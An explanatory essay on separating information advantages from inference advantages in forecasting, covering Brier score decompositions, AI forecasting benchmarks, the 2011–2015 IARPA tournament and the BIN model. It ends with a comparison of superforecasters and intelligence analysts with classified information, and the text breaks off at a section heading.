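# Information gathering and better inference as sources of AI advantage

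## What an information edge and an inference edge are, and how to tell them apart

A forecaster can be more accurate than others in two basic ways. An information edge is having evidence that others lack, and an inference edge is drawing better conclusions from evidence that everyone has. The same applies to an intelligence analyst, a stock picker, or an AI system that searches the web and estimates the probability of events next month. Both edges improve scores, so telling them apart takes some care.

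Suppose Ana and Ben have both read a newspaper article about stalled pay talks at a port, and each has to say how likely a strike is before the end of the month. Ana has also seen a letter in which the union's leaders promise their members no strike before spring. She says 3%, Ben says 40%, and no strike happens. Now suppose there is no letter, but the article mentions near the end that the law requires six weeks' notice of a strike and that the union has given none. Both read this, but only Ana works out that a strike this month is nearly impossible. She says 3%, while Ben relies on the angry quotes at the top and says 40%. The forecasts and the outcome are the same as before, so someone who saw only those couldn't tell the two cases apart.

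Evidence here means only the documents, data and messages that reached the forecaster. When Ana had the letter, she had an information edge, which is an advantage that comes from having evidence that others lack, through access or search. Without the letter, she had an inference edge, which is an advantage that comes from drawing more accurate conclusions from the same evidence.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. Ana scores 0.0009 and Ben 0.16, while someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

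### Splitting the score

Let q be the correct probability of the event given the evidence: among all the cases in which a forecaster would hold exactly this evidence, the share in which the event follows. Let p be the probability that the forecaster states. With probability q the event happens and the forecaster scores (1−p)²; otherwise the score is p². So the expected score on one question is

q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = q − 2qp + p² = q(1−q) + (q−p)²

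where the last step just adds and subtracts q². Averaging over questions gives

expected Brier score = E[q(1−q)] + E[(q−p)²].

(This assumes that p is connected with the outcome only through the evidence, which is what it means for the evidence to be all that the forecaster has.) *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) proves the identity, and *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) extends it to every scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts.

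The quantity E[q(1−q)] is the floor, the best average score anyone could reach with that evidence. It does not depend on the forecaster's own number p, so only more evidence can lower it. The remainder, E[(q−p)²], is the inference error, and for a given body of evidence only better inference reduces it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's result also implies that extra evidence never raises the floor. Extra evidence can still raise the inference error if the forecaster uses the larger body of evidence badly.

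The main practical difficulty is that nobody can observe q for a one-off event. Calibration, meaning whether events that a forecaster puts at 70% happen 70% of the time, is easier to check but misses a lot. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, q is 0.9 for half of the events and 0.1 for the other half, given the evidence, but the forecaster ignores the evidence and always says 0.5. Half of the events happen, so the calibration is perfect, yet the inference error is 0.16. Something similar happens in practice. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI agents, and the best calibrated, which ran on xAI's Grok 4.20, was also the least accurate.

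The floor holds because of the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory by which processing the evidence cannot add information about the outcome that the evidence lacked. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states the condition that everything the conclusion contains about the outcome has to come through the evidence. Summarising a file, rereading it or running a bigger model over it can at most move p closer to q.

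Better inference can still improve forecasts. In *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, the forecasting company FutureSearch looked for tensions among an AI agent's own forecasts, such as an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. Repairing these improved the average score of all nine agents tested, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, though only four of the gains were statistically significant. The agents did no new searching, but a forecast on one question may carry over evidence that the agent found for another, so this is not quite pure inference. The most consistent agent gained least, and FutureSearch concludes that beating an agent which is accurate because it is consistent will take new information about the world. That conclusion seems too quick, because the repair removes only one kind of inference error and others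 may remain.

The inequality also concerns ideal reasoners, whereas real ones have limited time and computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in cipher. Mathematically, the message contains a lot of information about the enemy's plans, but it is useless to anyone who cannot break the cipher. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play using only the rules of its games and practice against itself. Standard information theory suggests that it learned almost nothing, which is plainly not a useful description.

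The distinction between information and inference still holds, but the floor is what a reasoner with unlimited computing power could reach, and it may be far below what anyone can reach in practice. In mathematics the floor is zero, because the axioms already settle whether a conjecture follows from them, yet some conjectures stay open for centuries. Computation therefore counts as inference here. If two codebreakers have the same intercepted message and only one breaks the cipher, that codebreaker has an inference edge, whereas stealing the key would have given an information edge.

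### A worked example

In an invented example, there are two pieces of evidence, A and B. Given A alone, the correct probability is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, so the floor is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Given both, it is 0.1 or 0.9, so the floor is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A human has only A and adds an inference error of 0.04, the same as someone would add by always answering 0.5. An AI has both pieces and adds no error. The human scores 0.25 and the AI scores 0.09, a gap of 0.16.

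How much of the gap comes from information depends on two more numbers, the human's error with both A and B and the AI's error with A alone. Suppose the human's error would be 0.06, since there is more to get wrong with B (saying 0.655 when 0.9 is correct gives an error of that size). Suppose also that the AI would make no error with A alone.

| | Human's inference | AI's inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
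| Evidence A | 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25 | 0.21 + 0 = 0.21 |
| Evidence A and B | 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15 | 0.09 + 0 = 0.09 |

The human's score starts at 0.25. Giving the human B first takes it to 0.15, and improving the inference then takes it to 0.09, so information accounts for 0.10 and inference for 0.06. It is equally correct to improve the inference first, which takes the score from 0.25 to 0.21. B then takes it to 0.09, so information accounts for 0.12 and inference for 0.04.

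The standard solution is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which credits each member of a team with its average contribution over all the orders in which the members could have joined. Here it credits information with 0.11 and inference with 0.05, which add up to the full 0.16. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the same averaging to divide differences between groups of human forecasters among bias, information and noise.

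They also give a case where the order matters much more. A forecaster has no information and is so noisy that the forecasts jump between 0 and 1 at random, for an expected score of 0.5. A perfect forecaster scores 0. If the noisy forecaster gets full information first, nothing improves, because the forecasts still jump at random. If the noise is removed first, the forecaster always says 0.5 and scores 0.25, and full information then lowers the score by the other 0.25. Information therefore explains either none of the gap or half of it, and the Shapley value averages these to a quarter. Averaging is a fair convention for dividing up a joint effect, but it doesn't reveal a true share, so it is better to see both results when the two orders give very different answers.

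### The main tests

An ordinary contest between the human and the AI would reveal only the 0.25 and the 0.09. The split also requires the other two cells of the table, and getting them takes an experiment. Without one, arguments about who is really better tend to stay unresolved. One such argument concerns ForecastBench, a benchmark that ranks AI forecasters against people. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters (the top 2% of forecasters in a tournament year, as chosen by the Good Judgment Project) object that many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sports and finance, where AI gains from access to data and not from judgment. Good Judgment has a stake in that comparison, but the objection is fair, and a leaderboard cannot settle it.

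The cleanest test is to give different reasoners the same evidence. They then share the same floor, which cancels when their scores are subtracted, so the difference in expected score is exactly the difference in inference error and can be measured without knowing q. Liptay and colleagues did this by past-casting, which uses questions that have already resolved, in this case 1,417 of them. When each AI agent did its own research in a frozen collection of about 15 million documents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first with a score of 0.131 (lower is better) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 0.143. When the models instead received identical research summaries and could not search, Gemini scored 0.141 and Opus scored 0.153. This suggests that Opus's lead came from the information it found rather than from better inference.

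A "reasoner" in such a test is a model plus its instructions. Gemini's score improved from 0.141 to 0.129 when it was given the same summaries with a longer prompt full of forecasting advice. That gain of 0.012 is as large as Gemini's lead over Opus on the shared summaries, so the ranking of the two might well depend on the prompt.

The converse test keeps the reasoner the same and changes the evidence. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) ran both tests on one set of prediction-market questions, 144 of which were scored. Every two days while the questions were open, it recorded the results from four commercial search services, and it later gave these records to language models. When four models read the same service's results, their scores differed by at most 0.027. Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores differed by up to 0.043 depending on which service's results it read.

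That comparison is easy to overstate. Most of the 0.043 comes from one poor service, Serper, and most of the 0.027 from one overconfident model, Claude Sonnet 5. Without those two, the spreads are 0.006 and 0.003. The result also depends on which models and services are in the sample. Changing the evidence doesn't isolate the floor, because the model's inference error can change too, as the human's error did in the worked example when it rose from 0.04 to 0.06.

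Experiments that remove one part of a system and measure the loss are called ablations. Switching off web search altogether is one example, and a finer version removes one document at a time. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed single news articles from a forecasting model's input and tracked changes in both its probability and its written reasoning. The forecast moved by more than 0.05 in 460 cases, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. At least for this model, reading the explanation is a poor substitute for the experiment, because an article can change the forecast without detectably changing the stated reasons.

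One can also run the same reasoner on the same evidence several times. Any variation in its forecasts is then noise, unrelated to the outcome, and counts as inference error. Averaging the forecasts gives a Brier score lower than the runs' mean score by exactly the variance between them. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus eight times on each of 200 hard questions and found an average standard deviation of 0.08, so averaging the runs would lower the Brier score by at least 0.006. On 38% of the questions, some runs were above 50% and others below. They had picked these questions partly because an earlier model's forecasts on them varied a lot. Each run also did its own searching in the frozen collection, so the spread mixes differences in what Opus found with differences in how it judged. A stricter test would give every run the same pages as well as the same collection.

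Two runs can have the same score but give different answers. In FutureSearch's *Run agents twice for fun and profit*, two runs of an Opus agent each scored 0.130 on 1,367 questions. Averaging their answers with those from one run each of two less accurate models gave a score of 0.125.

Another test, which doesn't require access to anyone's evidence, is whether an ideal user would do better with both forecasters' predictions than with the better forecaster's alone. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes this as a measure of what human decisions add to an AI's predictions. If the decisions add something, either the humans had evidence that the AI lacked, or the AI had that evidence and failed to use it. Tao and colleagues tried a simple version of the test with market prices. Blending the models' forecasts into the price did not improve on the price alone,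 so there is no sign that the forecasts contained anything the traders had missed.

Two things can spoil all of these tests. One is leakage, when evidence from after the cutoff date gets into a past-casting test. Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after 60 of the questions had settled, using filters meant to exclude later pages. The results from one service, Exa, came close to stating the outcome for 92% of the questions. Gemini scored 0.080 with those results, against 0.224 with search results recorded live from another service (lower is better). Without that comparison, the 0.080 would have looked like the result of excellent inference.

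The other is sample size. In FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), a lead of 0.010 over about 1,800 questions has a margin of error of roughly 0.003 either way, even though both systems answered the same questions, which removes most of the luck. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions. With a few dozen questions, the difference between nearly any two competent forecasters is within the margin of error.

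### Which side search belongs on

Search is hard to classify as either an information edge or an inference edge. Looking things up brings in evidence, but deciding what to look up takes reasoning, often sophisticated reasoning. And a forecaster who never opens a public document lacks that information only in a weak sense.

Two of Tao and colleagues' questions illustrate poor inference and missing information. The first was whether the Panama Canal would have more than 225 transits in a certain week. All the models had read that the canal's caps allowed at most 226, so the week would have had to hit the maximum exactly. Three of the four still put the chance between 43% and 60%, while the market put it at 6%. This was clearly bad inference, because the models had read about the cap. The second question concerned an album's first-week sales. Every search service returned projections of at most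 46,000 units, but the market gave a 99% chance to more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. The models lacked evidence because the searches didn't reach the sales-tracking data that contained the useful signal.

Public facts that a better query would have found fall between an information edge and an inference edge. Tao and colleagues examined 111 forecasts that trailed the market badly and attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missed public information as to misreading. A language model that already knew the outcomes labeled the causes, and hindsight makes a missed fact look easier to find than it was. But even with perfect labels, one could describe the result as a lack of information or as poor reasoning about where to look.

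*RAP* (2026), a study of AI agents that track which research topics are gaining attention, separates the two stages. It computes the answer that the full collection of papers supports and the answer implied by the papers still visible to the agent at the end of its search, then compares both with the agent's own judgment. A gap between the two computed answers means the agent failed to gather representative evidence, while a gap between the second answer and the agent's judgment means it misinterpreted the papers it could see. The study found both kinds of failure.

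Under the convention that fits this method, evidence is whatever reached the forecaster. A forecaster who finds an obscure public report therefore has an information edge over one who doesn't, even if finding it took great skill. A forecaster who has the report but overlooks its crucial line has made an inference error. Some readers will find it unfair to credit good searching to information. But if everything public counted as evidence, the floor would depend on the contents of the whole internet. An experimenter can't hold those fixed, but can record the pages an agent opened.

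### What a piece of evidence is worth

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the amount by which a signal would reduce a decision-maker's expected loss if she used it as well as possible. This is the most she should pay for the signal. In the earlier example with evidence A and B, suppose a trader can take a bet that wins 100 dollars if the event happens and loses 100 if it doesn't. With A alone, she bets when q is 0.7, expecting 40, and stays out when it is 0.3, so she makes 20 on average. With B as well, she bets when q is 0.9, expecting 80, and makes 40 on average, so B is worth up to 20 dollars to her. If she would bet the same way whatever B contained, it would be worth nothing. B is worth less to a less able user, since it improves the ideal reasoner's Brier score by 0.12 but the human's by only 0.10. Its value also depends on what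 evidence she already has. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which the outcome depends on whether two coin flips differ, so one flip is worthless alone but both together determine the outcome.

The value of evidence depends on the decision. The statistician David Blackwell showed that one body of evidence is better than another for every decision exactly when the poorer evidence can be imitated by adding random noise to the richer or throwing part of it away. A and B together outrank A alone in this sense, since one can always ignore B. But most real pairs have no such ranking. Satellite photographs may be better for counting tanks and intercepted calls better for learning when they will move, so whether the analyst with the photographs or the one with the calls is better informed depends on the decision.

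## The US forecasting tournament of 2011–2015: why superforecasters were more accurate

Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament on world politics and economics. Five university teams recruited volunteers, who gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The team with the lowest average Brier score won. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that their own team, the Good Judgment Project, won in all four years, and that its volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after the second year.

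The best volunteers had no secret sources, and anyone else could have read the same news. But some volunteers put in far more work than others, so the best may have seen more of the evidence as well as drawing better inferences from it.

### Training, teams and selection

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the Good Judgment Project ran inside the tournament. In the first year, the project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Team members shared articles and argued on a website, but each made their own forecasts.

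The third treatment, selection, was not randomly assigned. After the first year the researchers took the 60 most accurate forecasters, five from each experimental condition, named them superforecasters and put them in five elite teams of 12. Their scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if luck had explained their first-year results. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. Untrained people working alone scored 0.26 in the last week, when they had much more news to go on.

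All three treatments improved accuracy. Mellers and colleagues attributed the superforecasters' lead largely to better resolution, meaning they were better at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Better resolution could come from having more evidence or from using it better.

### The bias-information-noise model

Satopää and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, built a statistical model called BIN (bias, information and noise) to find out which it was. They introduce it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice, over many rounds, and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. With no evidence, the right answer is always 0.25, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875.

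A forecaster who learns the first toss should forecast 0 after a tail and 0.5 after a head. Her forecasts now have a variance of 0.0625. Their covariance with the outcome, which measures her information, is also 0.0625, so all of the variation tracks the outcome. This information lowers her score to 0.125.

Now suppose she hears about two tosses, but one of them is unrelated to the game. She doesn't realise this, so she forecasts 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. The covariance is still 0.0625, so she has as much information as before. But the variance has risen to 0.1875, and the extra 0.125 is noise. Her score is 0.25, which is worse than if she had ignored both tosses and kept forecasting 0.25.

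Bias is a shift in the average forecast. If she learns the first toss but believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she forecasts 0% after tails and 60% after heads. Her average forecast is 30%, but the event happens only 25% of the time.

The parts add up neatly. Write Y for the outcome and p for the forecast. Then

E[(Y−p)²] = Var(Y) + Var(p) − 2Cov(p,Y) + (E[p]−E[Y])²

and since Var(p) is information plus noise,

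expected Brier score = Var(Y) − information + noise + bias².

For the noisy forecaster this gives 0.1875 − 0.0625 + 0.125 + 0 = 0.25. The noise cuts her resolution by about two thirds, from 0.0625 to 0.021, without changing her information, so better resolution need not mean more information.

Measured on probabilities, however, the parts get mixed up. The forecaster who overrates heads comes out with 0.015 of noise, though nothing about her mistake is random, because it moves her 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves her 0 where it was. The BIN model therefore works on a scale without limits. Behind each event it places a hidden number Z*, the sum of everything that pushes towards the event or against it. Z* follows a bell curve with variance 1, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. The mean of the curve sets the base rate, so that a mean of −0.84, for example, makes the event 20% likely. Each forecaster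 has a reading Z of the hidden number, which also follows a bell curve, and

information γ = Cov(Z, Z*)

noise δ = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

bias μ = E[Z] − E[Z*].

Information runs from 0 (knowing nothing) to 1 (knowing everything), while noise has no upper limit. The forecaster states the probability

p = Φ(Z / √(1−γ))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For someone without noise or bias this is exactly right, because Z* is then centred on Z and has a variance of 1−γ left over.

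The formula relies on the model's main assumption, that forecasters don't know about their own noise and bias, and nobody could separate the parts without it. Suppose the forecaster in the coin game knew that one of the two tosses was irrelevant, but not which one. She would say 0.5 after two heads, 0.25 after one and 0 after none. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and anyone analysing them would conclude that she had no noise and half as much information. Satopää and colleagues argue that the Brier score gives people a reason to remove any error they know about, so they should be unaware of the errors that remain. This is plausible, but some people surely have a rough idea of how unreliable they are and hedge a little. The model would then mistake part of their noise for a lack of information.

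### Results 30 days before the outcome

The main analysis covers yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, coded so that "yes" always means a change from the status quo. It uses the forecast each person held 30 days before the question resolved. The percentages below are shares of the less accurate group's expected score under the model, divided up using the Shapley value.

| Comparison | Brier scores | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
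| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained individuals and trained individuals | 0.21, 0.19 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19, 0.14 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14, 0.08 | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19, 0.08 | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |

(Untrained individuals have two different scores because the comparisons use different sets of questions.)

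In the last row, about half of the gap comes from noise, a third from bias and a sixth from information. Under the model, it is nearly certain that superforecasters had less noise and more information than untrained individuals, but the probability that they had less bias is only 90%. Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, which surprised its designers, who had meant it to correct biases.

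Satopää and colleagues also estimated that removing all noise would cut the less accurate group's error score by about 50%. Removing all bias would cut it by about 25%, as would supplying full information.

Sixty days before a question resolved, superforecasters had less noise and less bias than trained teams but hardly more information. Closer to the date, their information advantage grew and their bias advantage shrank, and about ten days out they were briefly more biased than the trained teams. The researchers suspect that some superforecasters were trying to win the tournament by forecasting 0% while the event could still happen.

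### Why more information gained so little

Information contributed least, even though the estimate of it rose from 0.32 for untrained individuals to 0.60 for superforecasters. Putting the published estimates into the model's formula for the expected score gives about 0.13 for a forecaster free of noise and bias with information of 0.32, and about 0.10 with 0.60. Nearly doubling the information therefore lowers the floor in the Brier split by only 0.03. The floor has little room to fall, since only about a fifth of these events happened and someone who always answered 20% would score 0.16.

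The untrained individuals were also far above their floor. Their noise was 1.02, three times their information, while the superforecasters' noise was 0.28. If the untrained group had the superforecasters' information but kept its own noise and bias, its expected score would improve by less than 0.02. The improvement would be small because a forecaster with more information makes more extreme forecasts (the division by √(1−γ) in the formula), and the untrained group's forecasts would still mostly reflect noise.

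### Is it really noise?

The same calculation gives expected scores of about 0.24 for untrained individuals and 0.13 for superforecasters, but the actual scores were 0.19 and 0.08. The model correctly predicts the gap between the groups, but its expected scores are both about 0.05 too high. The superforecasters' actual score is even better than the floor of 0.10 that the model implies for them.

Part of the reason may be how the model handles extreme forecasts. The paper changed every forecast of exactly 0 to 0.0001. On the model's scale, 0.0001 is far from 0.01, but the two earn nearly the same Brier score. Disagreement between people who say "impossible" and people who say "1%" can therefore look like a lot of noise in the model while barely affecting their Brier scores.

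Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term could absorb any error in the model. But the method recovered the right values from simulated data, including data that broke some of its assumptions. The researchers also ran a small experiment in which people predicted the moves of computer players in a repeated game. When participants saw more rounds, or a record corrupted at random or in one direction, the model correctly attributed the change to information, noise or bias. These results are good evidence that the method can work, but they do not show that the tournament data fit the model.

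Overconfidence counts as noise in the model, because random error on the model's scale pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1. Most people would call systematic overconfidence a bias, and the training included an explicit warning against it. Mellers and colleagues had already found that trained forecasters were less overconfident. The reductions in noise and in overconfidence may therefore partly be the same result, so the finding that debiasing training did not work by reducing bias is less surprising than it sounds.

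The model also counts stable differences between people as noise. It has one bias figure for each group, so if half of a group always forecasts too high and the other half too low, their biases cancel and the model treats the spread as noise, even though each person errs consistently.

When a volunteer didn't update a forecast, the researchers carried the last one forward. In the second year, people working alone made an average of 1.4 forecasts per question, compared with 7.8 for superforecasters. Many of the untrained group's "30-day" forecasts must therefore have been considerably older, which would lower the group's measured information and probably raise its noise. Mellers and colleagues found that the benefits of training and teams remained after they adjusted for the timing and number of forecasts, but they report no such check for superforecasters.

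Selection also complicates the comparison. The superforecasters were chosen for their low Brier scores, which very noisy forecasters can't get over many questions, so low noise was close to an entry requirement. They then got a flattering title and excellent teammates, and the comparison can't separate what they brought from what the elite teams added. The randomised treatments are better evidence here, and noise was the largest component in those as well. The general finding about noise therefore doesn't depend on the superforecasters, although the 23.5% figure does.

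It is uncertain how far these findings apply outside the tournament. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that superforecasters are about 1.5% of a self-selected group, and that tournament questions are much more clearly defined than real problems.

### Information edge or inference edge

Noise counts as inference error, and so does most bias, but correcting bias can take research. A forecaster may have to look up old stock prices or count past arms embargoes to learn how often a kind of event happens, and one who does so has more evidence than one who guesses.

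The BIN model's information component could reflect either information gathering or inference, because it measures the signals that people used, not the ones they had. The model cannot distinguish someone who never opened an article from someone who read it but missed the point, since both get a lower γ.

Superforecasters may have had more evidence than other forecasters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share relevant news. According to the 2019 review by Mellers and colleagues, frequency of updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy in the tournament, and people who update often have probably read more. But updating well also takes judgment. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found that the better forecasters revised in small steps, as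 someone with little noise in their judgments would also do.

The superforecasters' lead probably came mostly from better inference. Information of both kinds accounts for a sixth of the gap by the Shapley value, or a little over a quarter counting the fall in the floor (0.03 out of 0.11). Some of the bias reduction may also be due to information, for the reason just given. To be more certain, researchers would have had to record what each volunteer read or give everyone the same material.

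### What happens when forecasts are combined

The project's winning entries combined many people's forecasts, and combining forecasts can itself create an information advantage. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each receives a different, independent tip that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had both tips should say about 84%. Averaging treats all disagreement and separate knowledge as noise, so it cannot combine the evidence from the two tips.

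*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a follow-up study by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, applied the BIN model to different ways of combining the tournament's forecasts. Averaging untrained individuals' probabilities 30 days before the outcome reduced noise, which improved the score by 0.07, but it also pulled forecasts towards 50% and lost some information, which worsened the score by 0.02. A Bayesian method that pushes the average further from 50%, on the assumption that a larger crowd holds more separate pieces of evidence, improved bias, information and noise. About half of its gain came from lower noise.

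Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, also improved all three, and they extracted the most information. They had the largest overall gain of any method that needed no record of past performance. That result comes from only two markets in a single year, but it makes sense that traders with different evidence would move the price in different directions until it reflected more evidence than any one of them had seen.

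Simply averaging superforecasters' forecasts worked about as well as any other way of combining them, except shortly before a question resolved. Satopää and colleagues conclude that most of the superforecasters' remaining disagreement was noise and that each had little information the others lacked, which fits with their teams having shared articles and arguments all along.

### The model applied to AI forecasters

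Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, including Satopää and Tetlock, applied the BIN model to an AI in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). They trained versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on 7,076 resolved news questions, using different scoring rules as the reward, and tested them on 965 others. Before this training, the model scored 0.186. Training with either the Brier score or the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, lowered its score to 0.165.

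The two versions reached similar accuracy in different ways. The Brier version improved by 5.8% of the untrained model's expected score through less bias, 3.7% through more information and 0.4% through less noise. The logarithmic version improved by 6.1%, 1.3% and 2.6%, respectively. When the researchers repeated both trainings with three different random seeds, the small difference in overall accuracy changed direction, but the Brier version still had more information and the logarithmic version still had less noise.

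Bias was the largest part for both, while noise was the largest part for people under every treatment. This comparison supports only tentative conclusions, because the questions and starting points differed and the study covers one language model and no human forecasters.

For each question, every version read the same summaries of news articles and none could search for more. The extra 3.7% that the BIN model labels information therefore came from better inference, not from access to more evidence.

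## Intelligence analysts with classified information against outsiders without it

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers made their forecasts from public news. In the tournament's third year, US intelligence analysts forecast many of the same events on a classified network, where they could also use intercepted messages and other secrets. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, count 139 shared questions, which ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014.

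This comparison is a natural experiment on the value of extra information. The analysts could read the newspapers too, so their lowest achievable error was no higher than the outsiders'. If they still didn't forecast more accurately, either the classified information added little on these questions or the analysts made larger inference errors.

The analysts used the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where they traded with points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market ran from 2010 to 2020 and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. By one interviewee's estimate, only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited it.

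### Where the 30% figure came from

The best-known claim is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than analysts who could read secret material. It comes from David Ignatius's column *More Chatter Than Needed*, published in The Washington Post on 1 November 2013, which criticised the National Security Agency's appetite for data. Citing an unnamed participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that its top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts with access to intercepts. He did not say how many questions the comparison covered or how the forecasts were scored.

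The claim soon spread without its details. Campbell (2015) quotes an NPR story from April 2014 that credits it only to "one report". Later writers, including some of the project's own researchers, attributed it to a study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official who managed the tournament, and his colleagues. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by a research consultancy, at first also described Goldstein's result as a win for superforecasters. The reviewers corrected this after readers objected, and Good Judgment then confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters.

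The finished study can't have been Ignatius's source. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared. They suggest he may have seen results from the second year, but they don't know. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, says in a comment on the review by technicalities and colleagues that someone leaked tournament information to Ignatius, and that much of the information about the analysts' performance is classified. The 30% figure may well be correct for some set of questions, but outsiders can't check it.

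### What Goldstein and colleagues compared

Goldstein and colleagues compared the price in the analysts' market with the Good Judgment Project's most accurate method for combining its volunteers' forecasts. This method, All Surveys Logit, took recent forecasts from both regular volunteers and superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and stronger results on psychological tests, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. Its average error was about 0.15, against 0.23 for the analysts' market, a reduction of 34.7%.

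The researchers chose this method from about twenty candidates after seeing the results, which usually makes the chosen method look better than it is. That probably matters little here, since they report that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

A bigger problem is that the two sides differed in how their forecasts were combined, as well as in what they knew. The project also ran a prediction market for outsiders, which technicalities and colleagues say did about as well as the analysts' market. The plain average of the outsiders' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. So the outsiders were ahead, level or behind depending on the method used to combine their forecasts.

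| | Prediction market | Best statistical method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts, with secret and public evidence | 0.23 | not measured |
| Outsiders, with public evidence only | about the same | 0.15 |

The headline figure compares opposite corners of this table, which differ in both access to secret evidence and method. Separating the two effects would require collecting analysts' probabilities directly and running them through the same algorithm, and no one has published such a result.

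There is good evidence that the method matters, though. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov 2017) reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 of the tournament's participants to prediction markets or to polls, where they stated probabilities. Over 261 events, the market beat the plain average of the polls, but polls of teams beat the market once the researchers gave recent forecasts and good forecasters more weight and recalibrated the result. The methods finished in the same order as in Goldstein's study, although nobody in this experiment had classified information.

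AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, as saying that the project beat the analysts' market by 25 or 30%. Superforecasters beat the project's own market by about the same margin. If both figures compare a market with the project's best forecasts, they also suggest that the two markets were about equally accurate.

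Who takes part also matters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that the advantage of elite crowds over less elite ones was substantially larger than the difference between markets and polls. All Surveys Logit gave more weight to the most accurate forecasters, which may explain part of its lead. The analysts' market had no such step, although traders with good records accumulate more points to trade with.

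In Good Judgment's reply to the criticism, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler use data from the tournament's fourth year, when the project first had a market only for superforecasters. They report no statistically significant difference in accuracy between this market and All Surveys Logit on the same questions. Since All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% the year before, they regard this as the closest available evidence on how a superforecaster market would have compared with the analysts' market.

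The reply weakens the idea that the analysts lost only because they used a market. But it combines two comparisons from different years with different questions, and a difference can fail to reach significance because there are too few questions. It also compares the top 2% of a large pool of volunteers with analysts who had not been selected for accuracy, and a market limited to the best 2% of analysts might have done much better too.

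Several smaller differences also favoured the outsiders. They received gift cards for taking part. The score averaged errors over the days a question stayed open, which rewards people for overstating the chance of events that would close it early. Only the outsiders' polls used that score as an incentive. Ruhl adds that analysts are specialists, so the price in a market on the rouble might partly reflect the views of an expert on the Horn of Africa trading on a break from work. Markets on classified networks also have few traders, which makes their prices less reliable.

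The fairest comparison in the study is therefore between the two markets, which roughly tied. Classified information may still have given the analysts an advantage that thin trading, less effort or worse judgment cancelled out.

### The same market against intelligence reports

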